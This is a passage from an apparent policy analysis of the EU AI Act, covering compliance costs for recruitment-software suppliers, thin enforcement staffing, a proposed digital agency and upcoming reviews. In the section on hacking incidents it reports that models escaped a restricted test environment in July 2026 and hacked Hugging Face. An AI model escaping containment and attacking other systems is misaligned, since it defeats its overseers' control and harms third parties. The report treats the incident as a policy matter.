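Suppliers would face higher costs. A supplier might have 50 customers that each receive 3,000 applications a year. If one applicant in 10,000 won €3,000, the supplier would pay €45,000 a year, or €900 per customer, plus legal fees. This could push some small suppliers out of the market. But most of the €900 is not a new cost to society, since rejected applicants bear it today.

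### Calls for stronger enforcement

Reacting to a series of hacking incidents, Voss also said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. He was referring to the general-purpose AI rules that require developers to guard against losing control of their models, not to the high-risk duties.

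Staffing figures partly support his argument. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the Commission's unit for evaluating such models had 36 staff when its new powers began in August. According to Uuk, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit in September. National authorities, some of which did not yet exist at the start of 2026, will oversee most high-risk systems instead.

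Some experts want a new European digital agency to close the enforcement gap (Euronews, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, 2026). If the agency took over supervision of high-risk systems, lawmakers would have to rewrite the parts of the Act that give that job to national authorities. Suppliers would get one answer about how the rules apply instead of up to 27. People might be less well protected if the agency knew less about local labour markets and languages, or if national authorities stopped preparing while they waited for it. Hiring more inspectors would be quicker and would not require a change to the law.

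Weak enforcement also hurts companies that follow the rules. The small recruitment software supplier in the earlier example spends about €97,000 a year on compliance. If its annual sales are €5 million, the maximum fine is €150,000, because small and medium-sized firms pay the lower of the two limits. A dishonest rival of the same size would save money by ignoring the duties unless its yearly chance of the maximum fine were above 65%, and no authority will inspect that often. The threat of a forced product withdrawal is a better deterrent, but only if suppliers expect inspections.

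Groups that oppose further loosening can therefore argue that adoption needs functioning authorities and a stable text more than lighter duties. The 43 organisations that wrote to the Commission in 2025 wanted it to enforce the law in full without reopening it. This approach would remove no protections and would make the December 2027 date more credible, but guidelines and courts would have to resolve defects in the text, such as the vague term "public services" in Article 27.

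### What the hacking incidents changed

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The hack could not have influenced the votes on the AI Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council had approved in June.

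It changed the debate about general-purpose models. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, and Uuk reports that several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter calling on the Commission to use its full powers over the most capable models, including fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' claims itself, for instance about computing power and test results. These demands concern the rules for models, not those for recruitment or credit scoring.

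The Commission's plans for the rest of its digital laws still point towards lighter rules. On the first page of its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, it mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents" alongside Russian attacks and wildfires, and promises to "further simplify" legislation. *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, which the Commission published the same day, says that Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president for technology, intends to pursue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law. The Swedish employers' group Svenskt Näringsliv welcomed the programme in *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*.

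Commissioner Michael McGrath said later that month that simplification "does not mean lowering standards or weakening protections", as Duball reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026). His statement is a promise about how the Commission will simplify and does not indicate a change of course.

So there is no sign that the incidents changed the politics of the high-risk rules. This is understandable, since an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers has little in common with a program that ranks job applicants, and the high-risk duties would not have prevented the hack. The incidents could still have indirect effects. New liability rules could cover both kinds of AI, and the AI Office, which also supervises some high-risk systems, may have fewer staff for that work if it has to deal with more incidents involving large models.

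### Reviews already on the calendar

Several planned reviews could turn these demands into proposals. The dates for 2028 and 2029 come from the text of Article 112 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | Review or plan | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Due in 2026 | Second yearly review of the uses in Annex III and the bans | The Commission could add or remove high-risk uses itself |
| First quarter of 2027 | Digital fitness check | Overlaps between the AI Act and other digital laws |
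| No date announced | Blueprint for the Industrial AI Strategy | Support for AI in industry |
| By 2 August 2028 | Report on the areas in Annex III, transparency and supervision | Whole new high-risk areas, through a new law |
| By 2 August 2029 | Evaluation of the whole Act | Any part of it, through a new law |

The industrial strategy could help adoption without changing the high-risk duties. Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, has been the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June 2026. He presented his approach to national representatives on the AI Board in November, but the blueprint had not yet appeared. If the strategy pays for training and technical help, it will address the lack of skills, which firms in most surveys cite as a barrier more often than legal uncertainty.

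The postponement has made the later reviews less useful. The August 2028 report was due two years after the Annex III duties began, but will now come only eight months after. The full evaluation in 2029 will cover 20 months of the Annex III duties instead of three years, and one year of the Annex I duties instead of two. If authorities need a year to open and finish their first cases, the 2028 report will contain little evidence on whether the duties work.

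The fitness check is the most likely route to an earlier change. The Jacques Delors Centre describes it as a second step in simplifying the EU's digital rules and says it will examine their cumulative effect. Public consultation closed on 11 March 2026, according to the newsletter *AI Act High-Risk Deadline*. The check could address one of ACT's main complaints, the unclear relationship between the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. Removing duplicate paperwork would not reduce protection, but each law has its own purpose, and a single shared form might leave out questions that only one of them requires.

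The check itself doesn't change the law, so the Commission would have to propose any changes afterwards. The AI Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, a proposal made on 31 March 2027 would enter into force on 6 December, four days after the Annex III duties begin.
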